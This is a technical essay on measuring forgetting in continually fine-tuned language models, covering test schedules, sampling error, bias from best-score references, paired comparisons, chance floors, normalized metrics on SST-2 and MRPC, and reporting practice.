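*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) reports that when image classifiers were tested after every training update, their accuracy on old tasks often dropped sharply just after training moved to a new task, a pattern known as the stability gap. With tests only every 100 or 1,000 updates, the drops largely disappeared from the results.

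Testing even once per stage is much better than testing only at the end of the sequence. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), the average score on tasks outside the sequence fell from 0.76 to 0.63 after a model learned to count objects in pictures. It rose back to 0.74 after the next stage, which taught the model to answer questions about pathology images. Without the test between those stages, the loss would have looked like 0.02 instead of 0.13.

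*Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) measures the size of a dip relative to the accuracy at the start of the stage:

stability gap = (accuracy before the stage − lowest accuracy during the stage) / accuracy before the stage

If SST-2 accuracy starts at 94%, drops to 61% early in the MRPC stage and ends the stage at 90%, the loss at the end is 4 points but the stability gap is 33/94, or 35%. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) also reports the average of each task's lowest accuracy. These figures matter if people use the model while it trains, but a dip matters much less if accuracy fully recovers and only the finished model is released.

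In a 200-step stage, a reasonable schedule is to test after steps 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 140 and 200. The early tests are close together because a collapse often comes soon after the switch to a new task. To save time, the tester can use 200 fixed examples from each old task for the first six tests and the full test set for the last. For SST-2, the six short tests add 1,200 sentences to the 872 in the full test. At 90% accuracy, a score on 200 examples has a typical error of about two points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point collapse but not a three-point dip.

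### Chance error and the best score

The typical chance error in a test score, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true accuracy and n the number of examples. At 85% accuracy on MRPC's 408 validation examples, this is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 408), or about 1.8 percentage points. If two scores had independent errors of this size, their difference would have a standard error of 2.5 points.

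The best of several noisy test scores tends to be too high, so forgetting measured as the drop from that score tends to be too high as well. Suppose a model's true accuracy on MRPC stays at 85% and its test scores have independent, normally distributed errors. The table shows how far the best score exceeds 85% on average.

| Number of scores | Excess of the best score, in standard errors | Apparent forgetting on MRPC |
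|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 1.74 | 3.1 |

The final score is still 85% on average, so the whole excess appears as forgetting. With three scores, a model that has forgotten nothing seems to have lost 1.5 points. The error is largest for the earliest tasks because the tester scores them most often, so the model can seem to forget older tasks more than newer ones even if it has forgotten neither.

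In practice the excess is smaller because testers normally reuse the same examples. A pair that is hard in one test is usually hard in the next, so the errors are correlated. If any two scores have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 1.5 points to about 0.75. If the model's answers don't change between tests, the excess is zero.

A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter in Lu's six-task sequence. It assumes true accuracies of 94% on SST-2, 90% on QNLI and 85% on the other tasks, with at most 1,000 test examples each. A model that forgot nothing would have an average forgetting score of about 1.1 points if the errors were independent, and about half a point if their correlation were 0.75. That is small compared with standard LoRA's 4.1 points on Qwen3-8B, but not compared with AdaLoRA's 1.3.

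Measuring forgetting from the score just after training on a task avoids this bias, provided the experimenter didn't choose that version of the model for its high test score. To measure from the best score instead, the experimenter can split the test examples in half, use one half to find the best stage, and use the other to measure how far the score falls after that stage.

The same reasoning applies to checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from different points in training. If an experimenter picks the checkpoint with the highest MRPC test score, that score is probably too high, and part of the later drop will not be real forgetting. The experimenter can avoid this by using a separate set of examples to choose the checkpoint.

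Razdaibiedina and colleagues kept such a set, but they decided when to stop training by checking validation accuracy on all the tasks seen so far. This is fair if labeled examples of the old tasks remain available. It would be misleading as a test of how well a model retains old tasks without their data, because the experimenter can stop training before accuracy on those tasks drops much.

### Comparing the same examples, over several runs

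Suppose a model gets 347 of the 408 MRPC examples right before the QQP stage and 331 afterward, a fall from 85.0% to 81.1%. With two separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points, so a fall of 3.9 could easily be chance. But if the tester compares the answers one by one and finds that 30 went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right, the standard error is

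√(30 + 14 − (30 − 14)² / 408) / 408 = 1.6 points

If changes in the two directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 would occur about 2% of the time. The paired comparison gives much stronger evidence from the same test.

Fine-tuning can change many of a model's answers even when its accuracy falls only slightly. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), a fine-tuned Llama 2 model scored 52.0% on a test where the original had scored 54.1%. The two models gave the same answer only 67.2% of the time, so about a third of the answers changed while accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

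A paired comparison shows whether two particular models differ on questions like these, but not whether another training run would give the same result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured in a single run, and much larger than the 3.4-point sampling error they expected from a test of that size.

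The low run also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore come from answer format, and a constrained test might make the runs look more alike.

To estimate how many runs a comparison of two methods needs, they use

seeds per method ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference between the methods. The constants give a 90% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With their σ of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 seeds per method, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. These seed counts are very rough because σ was estimated from only three runs, which give it a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

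Measuring forgetting may take fewer seeds than measuring final accuracy. The tester can subtract each run's later score from its earlier one before averaging, so a run that scores a few points low throughout doesn't distort the estimate of forgetting. This won't help if the amount of forgetting varies between runs.

### A protocol for re-testing

1. Before training, fix the prompt, the label words and the rule for matching written answers, and use them for every test. Make sure no label contains another. If any of these has to change, run all the earlier tests again.
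2. Set aside some training examples for choosing checkpoints and settings. Use the test examples only to fill in the accuracy matrix, and state whether old-task data influenced any choice during later stages.
3. Test the base model on every task in the sequence, including those it will learn last.
4. State what the model receives at test time: an instruction, a list of permitted labels, a separate output layer or a separate adapter. Compare methods only when they receive the same help.
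5. During each stage, test 200 fixed examples from every earlier task at closely spaced early steps and a few later ones.
6. After each stage, run the full test on every task, including tasks still to come. Save the written answer to each example and the loss on each label of every task. The tester can then compute scores for one task's labels or for all of them without running the model again.
7. Report accuracy under label scoring and free generation, along with the share of written answers that are valid labels.
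8. Count each loss from the score just after training. If the best score is also of interest, find the best stage on half of the test examples and measure the loss on the other half.
9. Compare answers to the same examples before and after each stage, and report how many went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.
10. Run at least three seeds for each task order, and more if the differences of interest are small. Compute the loss within each run, then report the average and every individual result, including failed runs.
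11. If accuracy falls sharply, run a recovery test with the base model as a control before describing the skill as erased.

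## Can accuracy losses on easy and hard tasks be compared?

Accuracy losses on easy and hard tasks can be compared only in a limited sense. A loss of 20 points means 20 more wrong answers per hundred on any task, but the same loss can leave a model with much of its skill on one task and no useful skill on another.

Suppose SST-2 accuracy falls from 95% to 75% and MRPC accuracy falls from 88% to 68%. About 51% of SST-2's validation sentences have the most common label, so a model that always gives that label scores about 51%. The trained model started 44 points above this baseline and is still 24 points above it, over half its original margin. On MRPC, about 68% of the validation pairs are paraphrases, so the trained model is now no more accurate than one that always answers "equivalent".

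### One collapse, three metrics

Two models can fall to the accuracy floor in different ways. The table shows a hypothetical model just after MRPC training and two later versions that score about 68%. The test set has 408 pairs, 279 of them equivalent.

| Model | Equivalent pairs right | Other pairs right | Accuracy | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after training | 262 of 279 | 97 of 129 | 88.0% | 91.4% | 0.72 |
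| Later, always "equivalent" | 279 of 279 | 0 of 129 | 68.4% | 81.2% | 0 |
| Later, errors of both kinds | 209 of 279 | 69 of 129 | 68.1% | 76.3% | 0.28 |

The model in the last row can still partly distinguish equivalent pairs from the others, since it answers "equivalent" for 75% of the equivalent pairs and 47% of the rest. Yet its accuracy is no higher than that of the model that ignores the input, and its F1 is lower. A tester who finds a score at the floor therefore needs the counts for each label before concluding that no skill is left.

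The collapse to "equivalent" lowers accuracy by 20 points, F1 by 10 points and Matthews correlation by 72 points (with the correlation multiplied by 100). Wang, Singh and colleagues average metrics like these in the overall GLUE score. They score CoLA by Matthews correlation, so a tester who computes forgetting from these scores gives a collapse on CoLA far more weight than a similar one on MRPC, probably without meaning to.

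Using one metric for every classification task removes this problem. Accuracy is the easiest to interpret, but Matthews correlation has a chance level that is always zero. Wang, Singh and colleagues use its three-class version for a separate diagnostic set, and that version would also suit MNLI.

A tester can also balance the labels in the test set. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) repeatedly altered individual facts stored in a model and tracked its performance on SST-2, MRPC and two other GLUE tasks. They used 200 test examples per task with equal numbers of each label, which lowers MRPC's accuracy floor to 50%. But they scored the answers by F1, and balancing the labels doesn't fix the floor for F1. If they used the ordinary F1 for "equivalent", a model that always gives that label scores 67% on a balanced set,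 and one that never gives it scores zero.

The accuracy expected from random guessing can also change during the sequence. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (Michel, Chierchia and colleagues, 2023) considers a classifier that guesses at random among all the labels introduced so far. With five tasks of two labels each, its accuracy falls from 50% after the first task to 10% after the last, and its forgetting score is 16 points, although it never learned anything. The same effect could occur in tests that make a model choose among the labels of every task. Michel and colleagues rescale accuracy and forgetting by the random classifier's results, which helps in comparing early stages with late ones. But they chose a scale that leaves the scores at the end of the sequence unchanged, including the final forgetting score.

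### Ceilings and skills the base model already had

A model that scores 95% on SST-2 can gain at most five points from later training, while one that scores 88% on MRPC can gain up to twelve. In an average of gains and losses, easy tasks can therefore offset less of the loss on other tasks.

When accuracy is near 100%, a small loss can also be a large proportional increase in errors. A fall from 95% to 93% means 40% more mistakes, while a fall from 88% to 86% means 17% more. In the opening example, the SST-2 error rate rises fivefold, from 5% to 25%, and the MRPC error rate rises 2.7 times, from 12% to 32%. The SST-2 loss is worse by this measure, whereas the MRPC loss is worse when each score is compared with its floor.

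Equal losses can also differ in how much of the lost accuracy the model had before fine-tuning. In the worked example earlier, the base model scored 93% on SST-2 and 70% on MRPC. If those scores apply here, the base model already had 18 of the 20 points lost on SST-2, and the SST-2 stage had added the other two, so the loss is mostly damage to an existing skill. On MRPC, the MRPC stage had added 18 of the 20 lost points, so the model mostly lost what it had learned in fine-tuning.

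Calculating this split involves no division, so it is stable even when a stage taught the model very little. But it depends on how well the tester prompts the base model. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), SST-2 scores ranged from 85% to 95% for a Gemini model and from 85% to 93% for a GPT model, depending on the prompting technique. With the plainest prompt, Gemini recognized 99% of the negative sentences but only 72% of the positive ones, so much of its shortfall came from a bias toward the negative label. Fine-tuning might correct such a bias and appear to have taught the model to recognize sentiment.

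### Five ways to express the same losses

Researchers often divide the loss on each task by another quantity to make losses comparable across tasks. In the table, r is the reference score, f the final score, c the floor, b the base model's score and s the score of a model trained only on that task. The example assumes that s equals the score just after training.

| Measure | Formula | SST-2, 95 to 75 | MRPC, 88 to 68 |
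|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | r − f | 20 points | 20 points |
| Relative loss | (r − f) / r | 21% | 23% |
| Share lost above the floor | (r − f) / (r − c) | 45% | 100% |
| Share of the training gain lost | (r − f) / (r − b) | 1,000% | 111% |
| Share of a single-task model's score kept | f / s | 79% | 77% |

### Relative loss

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) measures forgetting by dividing each final score by the score just after training and subtracting the result from 1. A value of 1 means complete forgetting and occurs when the final score is zero. This is reasonable for tasks on which a model with no skill would score zero, such as writing out the answer to a sum. But on a two-label task, a model could score zero only by getting every question wrong, which takes as much knowledge as getting every question right.

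The largest relative loss a model can plausibly have depends on the number and balance of the labels. Falling to the floor is a loss of 23% for MRPC and 46% for SST-2. For DBpedia, which has 14 labels, it is about 93% if the labels are equally common and the model starts at 96%. Averaging relative losses would therefore make models seem to forget DBpedia much more thoroughly than MRPC when they have lost both completely.

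The same problem affects the relative losses that Luo, Yang and colleagues report for general knowledge. BLOOMZ-7.1B's accuracy on four-option questions fell from 33.1% to 25.6%. This is a relative loss of only 23%, but since guessing would score about 25%, the model lost 92% of its margin above chance.

### Share of the score above the floor

This measure comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by losing a skill. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes a similar approach in a public ranking of language models, which rescales each test so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

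In the post's own example, model A scores 0 on a writing test and 52 on a two-choice test, while model B scores 10 and 40. The raw averages are 26 and 25, so A appears better. Rescaling turns A's 52 into 4 and B's 40 into 0, because the leaderboard's rule, set out in Hugging Face's *Raw results to normalized results*, counts anything below the guessing level as zero. The averages are now 2 and 5, and B is ahead. (The post gives slightly different rescaled scores, but the ranking is the same.)

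Measuring forgetting as the share of above-floor accuracy lost raises three difficulties. The first is the choice of floor. Hugging Face sets it at one divided by the number of answer options, which gives 50% for MRPC, but always choosing the most common label scores 68%. A fall from 88% to 68% counts as a 53% loss if the floor is 50%, and as a 100% loss if the floor is 68%.

Scores can also fall below the floor. In the study by Luo, Yang and colleagues, mT0-3.7B fell from 31.0% to 20.1% on the four-option questions, losing 181% of its lead over guessing. A model that switched from mostly correct MRPC answers to always saying "not equivalent" would fall from 88% to 32% and lose 280%. One such task could dominate the average. Treating scores below the floor as equal to the floor limits each loss to 100%, but it also hides the model's switch to a single answer.

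Finally, the measure is unstable for a model that barely learned the task. If accuracy on MRPC falls from 70% to 69%, the model loses half of its lead over the floor by getting only four more pairs wrong. Dividing by the distance from the floor to 100% avoids this, because that distance is the same for every model. The two losses in the opening example become 41% for SST-2 and 63% for MRPC. However, these figures no longer give the share of its own skill that the model lost.

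### Share of what training gained

To estimate how much of the gain from a training stage remains, a researcher could divide the later loss by that gain. *ARROW* (2026) uses a similar measure of forgetting for agents that learn by trial and error. On its scale, 0 is the performance of an untrained agent and 1 is the performance of an agent trained only on the task being measured. An untrained agent usually performs badly, so the performance levels at 0 and 1 are far apart.

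A pretrained language model may score almost as well on SST-2 before fine-tuning as after it. In the example, training raised accuracy from 93% to 95%, so the 20-point loss is 1,000% of the gain. If the base model had scored 94%, which takes only about nine more correct sentences, the loss would be 2,000% of the gain. If it had scored 95%, the percentage would be undefined because the gain would be zero.

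Other benchmarks handle this problem by choosing tasks with room to improve. *Continual World* (2021), a set of robot-control tasks, excludes trivial tasks because its transfer measure would divide by zero on them. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents improve with experience and includes only tasks on which every system starts well below the maximum score.

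They measure learning by subtracting an agent's score without any memory of earlier problems from its score with that memory, then dividing by the headroom:

normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum − score without)

*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) notes that this needs a positive denominator and an extra test without memory, and reports normalized rewards instead. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) uses both kinds of score but warns that a common scale doesn't make results from different test procedures strictly comparable.

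The formula comes from education research, where it is known to overcorrect for ceilings and favor groups of students who start with high scores (*A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, 2016). For example, a rise from 93% to 95% on SST-2 and a rise from 70% to 78.6% on MRPC both count as 29% of the headroom, but they may not be equally hard to achieve.

Cohen's d is the preferred measure for this comparison. It divides the change in scores by the spread of scores among students. Someone testing a language model could instead divide by the spread of scores across random seeds. This would show whether a loss exceeds the ordinary variation between runs, but it would make a small loss look large on a task whose scores vary very little between runs.

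### Comparison with another model

A tester can avoid asking how much a stage added by comparing the final model with a separate model that never went through the sequence. Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, divide accuracy on the first set of data by the accuracy of a network trained on all the data at once. They average this ratio over the later stages:

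retention = average of (accuracy on the first set after stage i / accuracy of the jointly trained network on that set)

One study compared datasets of very different difficulty. Its jointly trained network reached 62.1% accuracy on bird species and 46.1% on sounds, so a raw score of 40% would be poor for birds and good for sounds. In one experiment, an ordinary network trained in stages retained 49% of the joint network's accuracy on the birds and 19% on the sounds.

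Kemker and colleagues didn't subtract a floor. This made little difference with 200 bird species and 100 kinds of sound, because guessing is right at most about 1% of the time, but it matters a great deal with two labels. In the opening example, the ratio is 79% for SST-2 and 77% for MRPC, so a model that has kept half its sentiment skill seems to have retained about as much as a model that always answers "equivalent".

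The ratio is also misleading when the comparison model has learned nothing. In *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs* (2019), some networks were too simple for a set of house-number photographs and performed at chance even when trained normally. Small random differences could then raise the ratio above 1. The study suggests using the ratio with the raw scores.

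Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) apply the same idea to eight writing tasks that use different metrics in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*. They divide each score by that of a model fine-tuned only on that task. Their larger model, trained on the tasks in turn with a few examples from earlier tasks mixed in, ended at 99.8% of the single-task scores.

On some of these tasks, though, a model may come close to 100% of its trained score without any training. Luo, Yang and colleagues later used five of the tasks and published scores from before and after training. BLOOMZ-7.1B scored 31.5 on headlines before training and 32.9 just after the headline stage, so the untrained model had 96% of the trained score. On writing explanations, it had 75%. These figures come from a different model, trained on tasks in sequence, so they don't give the exact starting points for Scialom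 and colleagues. Still, 98% on headlines could mean that the model had lost about half of what it learned.

The choice of comparison model changes what the shortfall means. *Knowing when we do not know* (2021) argues that a model trained on all the data is an unsuitable standard for incremental learning, and instead uses a model trained on each task alone. Joint training can raise scores because learning one task can improve performance on another, as Wang, Singh and colleagues found on GLUE, so comparison with a jointly trained model tends to make sequential training look worse. Under either standard, the shortfall includes both forgetting and failure to learn the task in the first place.

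The methods being compared can also set the scale. In one graph in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), 0 is the lowest accuracy that either of two methods reached during training, and 1 is the highest. This makes the curves' shapes easy to compare. But if both methods stayed between 94% and 95%, a one-point fall would cover the full height of the graph, and adding a third method could change every value. Asawa and colleagues avoid this in their overall scores by comparing every system with the same fixed model.

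### Measures based on probabilities

Accuracy changes only when the model's answer changes. Suppose the correct label for a review has a probability of 99% after the SST-2 stage and 60% after the MRPC stage. The answer is still right, but the cross-entropy loss on the label has risen from 0.01 to 0.51. On an easy task, where most correct labels start with a high probability, the loss can reveal damage that accuracy doesn't show.

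Measuring loss also brings the floors closer together. A model that ignores the input and predicts each label at its actual frequency has an average loss of 0.69 on SST-2 and 0.63 on MRPC. But the loss has no upper limit. A correct label that the model gives a probability of 0.1% contributes 6.9, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. If the model has started answering sentiment questions with paraphrase labels, the loss on "positive" will be high for that reason alone, unless the tester rescales the probabilities to cover only the permitted labels.

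In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Damjan Kalajdzievski measures forgetting without using the correct answers. He calculates how well the fine-tuned model predicts the base model's predictions. Gains on some examples therefore can't cancel out losses on others, and a low score for the base model matters less.

The measure starts above zero even with no training, because the base model isn't certain of its own predictions. A tester should therefore subtract the starting value before comparing tasks. In Kalajdzievski's experiments with a Llama 2 model, this kind of forgetting, measured on encyclopedia text, was nearly linear in the loss on the new training data. A straight line explained 95% of the variation in forgetting for one dataset and 97% for another.

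But it counts any change, including improvement. If the base model gets 30% of MRPC pairs wrong and training corrects half of them, every correction counts as forgetting. To measure what a later stage did to MRPC, a tester should compare the final model with the copy saved just after the MRPC stage. Even then, correcting one of that copy's remaining mistakes would raise the forgetting score.

Perplexity also has a problem of scale. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a rise from 10 to 20 doubles it, while a rise from 100 to 110 adds only a tenth. Khadangi (2026), in *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns*, reports cumulative forgetting in perplexity across web text, encyclopedia articles and worked math problems. To decide how much old material to replay, the training software instead uses the logarithm of perplexity,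 and divides by the reference level when that level is large. Khadangi also warns that the math scores measure how well the model predicts the text of the solutions, not whether it can solve the problems.

### When two averages rank methods in opposite orders

These choices can decide which method appears to forget less. In the next example, two methods start from the same scores.

| Method | SST-2 | MRPC | Mean raw loss | Mean share lost above the floor |
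|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 to 75 | 88 to 86 | 11 points | 28% |
| B | 95 to 93 | 88 to 70 | 10 points | 47% |

B forgets slightly less than A in raw points, but A forgets much less as a share of accuracy above the floor, because B has lost 18 of its 20 points above the MRPC floor. The ranking reverses because dividing by the distance to the floor makes a point lost on MRPC count about twice as much as a point lost on SST-2. One point is 5% of the accuracy above the floor on MRPC and 2.3% on SST-2.

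The size of A's advantage depends on the floor. If the tester uses 50% for both tasks, A and B are nearly tied, with shares lost of 25% and 26%. If a paper reports only the normalized average, switching the floor from always guessing the most common label to guessing at random could greatly change its apparent result.

There is a good case for comparing losses in raw points. They require no floor, base score or second model, so nobody can choose those to suit a favored method. They also correspond to mistakes a user sees. If a shop sends the model 100 reviews and 100 question pairs that resemble the test data, method A makes 22 more mistakes than before and method B makes 20 more. B is slightly better for that shop if the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

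Someone who needs a working paraphrase detector should choose A. At 70%, B's detector is barely more accurate than always giving the same answer, and a two-point lead on 408 pairs could easily be chance. Raw points are better for estimating the harm from errors, and shares above the floor are better for judging whether a skill is still useful. An average over tasks doesn't show which of these matters, so the choice should depend on the intended use.

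Psychologists have had the same dispute about people. According to the review *Measuring forgetting*, Slamecka and McElree found that extra study raised initial recall but had little effect on how fast people forgot, and concluded that groups can be compared even if their initial recall differs. Loftus objected that such comparisons have scaling problems, and used radioactive decay as a model. A large lump of radioactive material loses more in a given time than a small one, but both lose the same fraction. By analogy, whether two groups forget at the same rate depends on whether one measures the amount or the fraction lost.

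*Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* reports four newer experiments in which people saw sentences two or four times, with a six-time condition in most of the experiments. The results agreed with those of Slamecka and McElree. Where the rates seemed to differ, some scores were already too low to show further forgetting. Likewise, when a model's MRPC accuracy is near its floor, it can't fall much further even if the model forgets more.

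### What SST-2 can still show

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. They examined 60 language-model benchmarks and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. Benchmarks with small test sets tended to be more saturated, as did older ones, though the trend with age was modest. Keeping the test answers private made no clear difference to saturation.

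Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

saturation index = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

Whether SST-2 counts as saturated on Akhtar and colleagues' index depends partly on how the standard error is calculated. They replace the number of examples with its square root, so that very large test sets don't dominate. If the best and fifth-best models scored 97% and 95% on SST-2's 872 validation sentences, the index would be 0.86, which they would call high. With the actual number of examples, it would be 0.01, which is low. When they tested this change on their 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, although the ranking of benchmarks was similar.

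SST-2 is still useful for detecting serious forgetting, even though it is too saturated to separate the best models. A forgetting test compares a model with its earlier self, and a fall from 95% to 75% is large enough to detect on a saturated test. A high starting score even helps, because it leaves plenty of room to fall and has less sampling error than a middling one.

It is much less useful for ranking methods that lose only a point or two of accuracy, or for measuring what a model learned from a sentiment stage. It may also miss damage to harder parts of the skill, such as understanding sarcasm or mixed opinions, if few of its sentences contain either.

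An easy test can also give a weak model a high score. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on recognizing what users were asking for. On the easy SNIPS dataset, 32 models scored above 80%, but none reached 80% on six harder datasets. BLOOM-7B scored 91.4% on SNIPS and did very badly on the other datasets.

Adding a harder sentiment task would address part of this. Yelp's five-star ratings would work well, since the model in the *GeRe* experiment scored only 64.7% on them just after training. Keeping SST-2 as well would help show how broad the loss is. A large fall in accuracy on both tasks would suggest general damage to sentiment classification, while a fall on Yelp alone might mean that the model had lost only the finer distinctions.

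### What to report before averaging

A report should present its main results as a full accuracy matrix that includes the base model's scores, along with the floor for each task and how the tester calculated it. It should list the raw accuracy loss for each task before any average. Counts of right answers for each label let readers calculate accuracy, F1 or Matthews correlation themselves. If the report also gives a normalized average, it should state the formula and how it treats scores below the floor.

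For method B, with the base scores used earlier, a summary of these figures would look like this:

| Task | Floor | Base model | Just after training | Final | Raw loss | Final lead over the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 51 | 93 | 95 | 93 | 2 | 42 |
| MRPC | 68 | 70 | 88 | 70 | 18 | 2 |

Unlike either average, the base scores show that Method B returned both tasks to exactly the accuracy they had before fine-tuning, so by this measure none of the gain from either stage remains. Method A kept 16 of the 18 points gained on MRPC but left SST-2 18 points below the base model.
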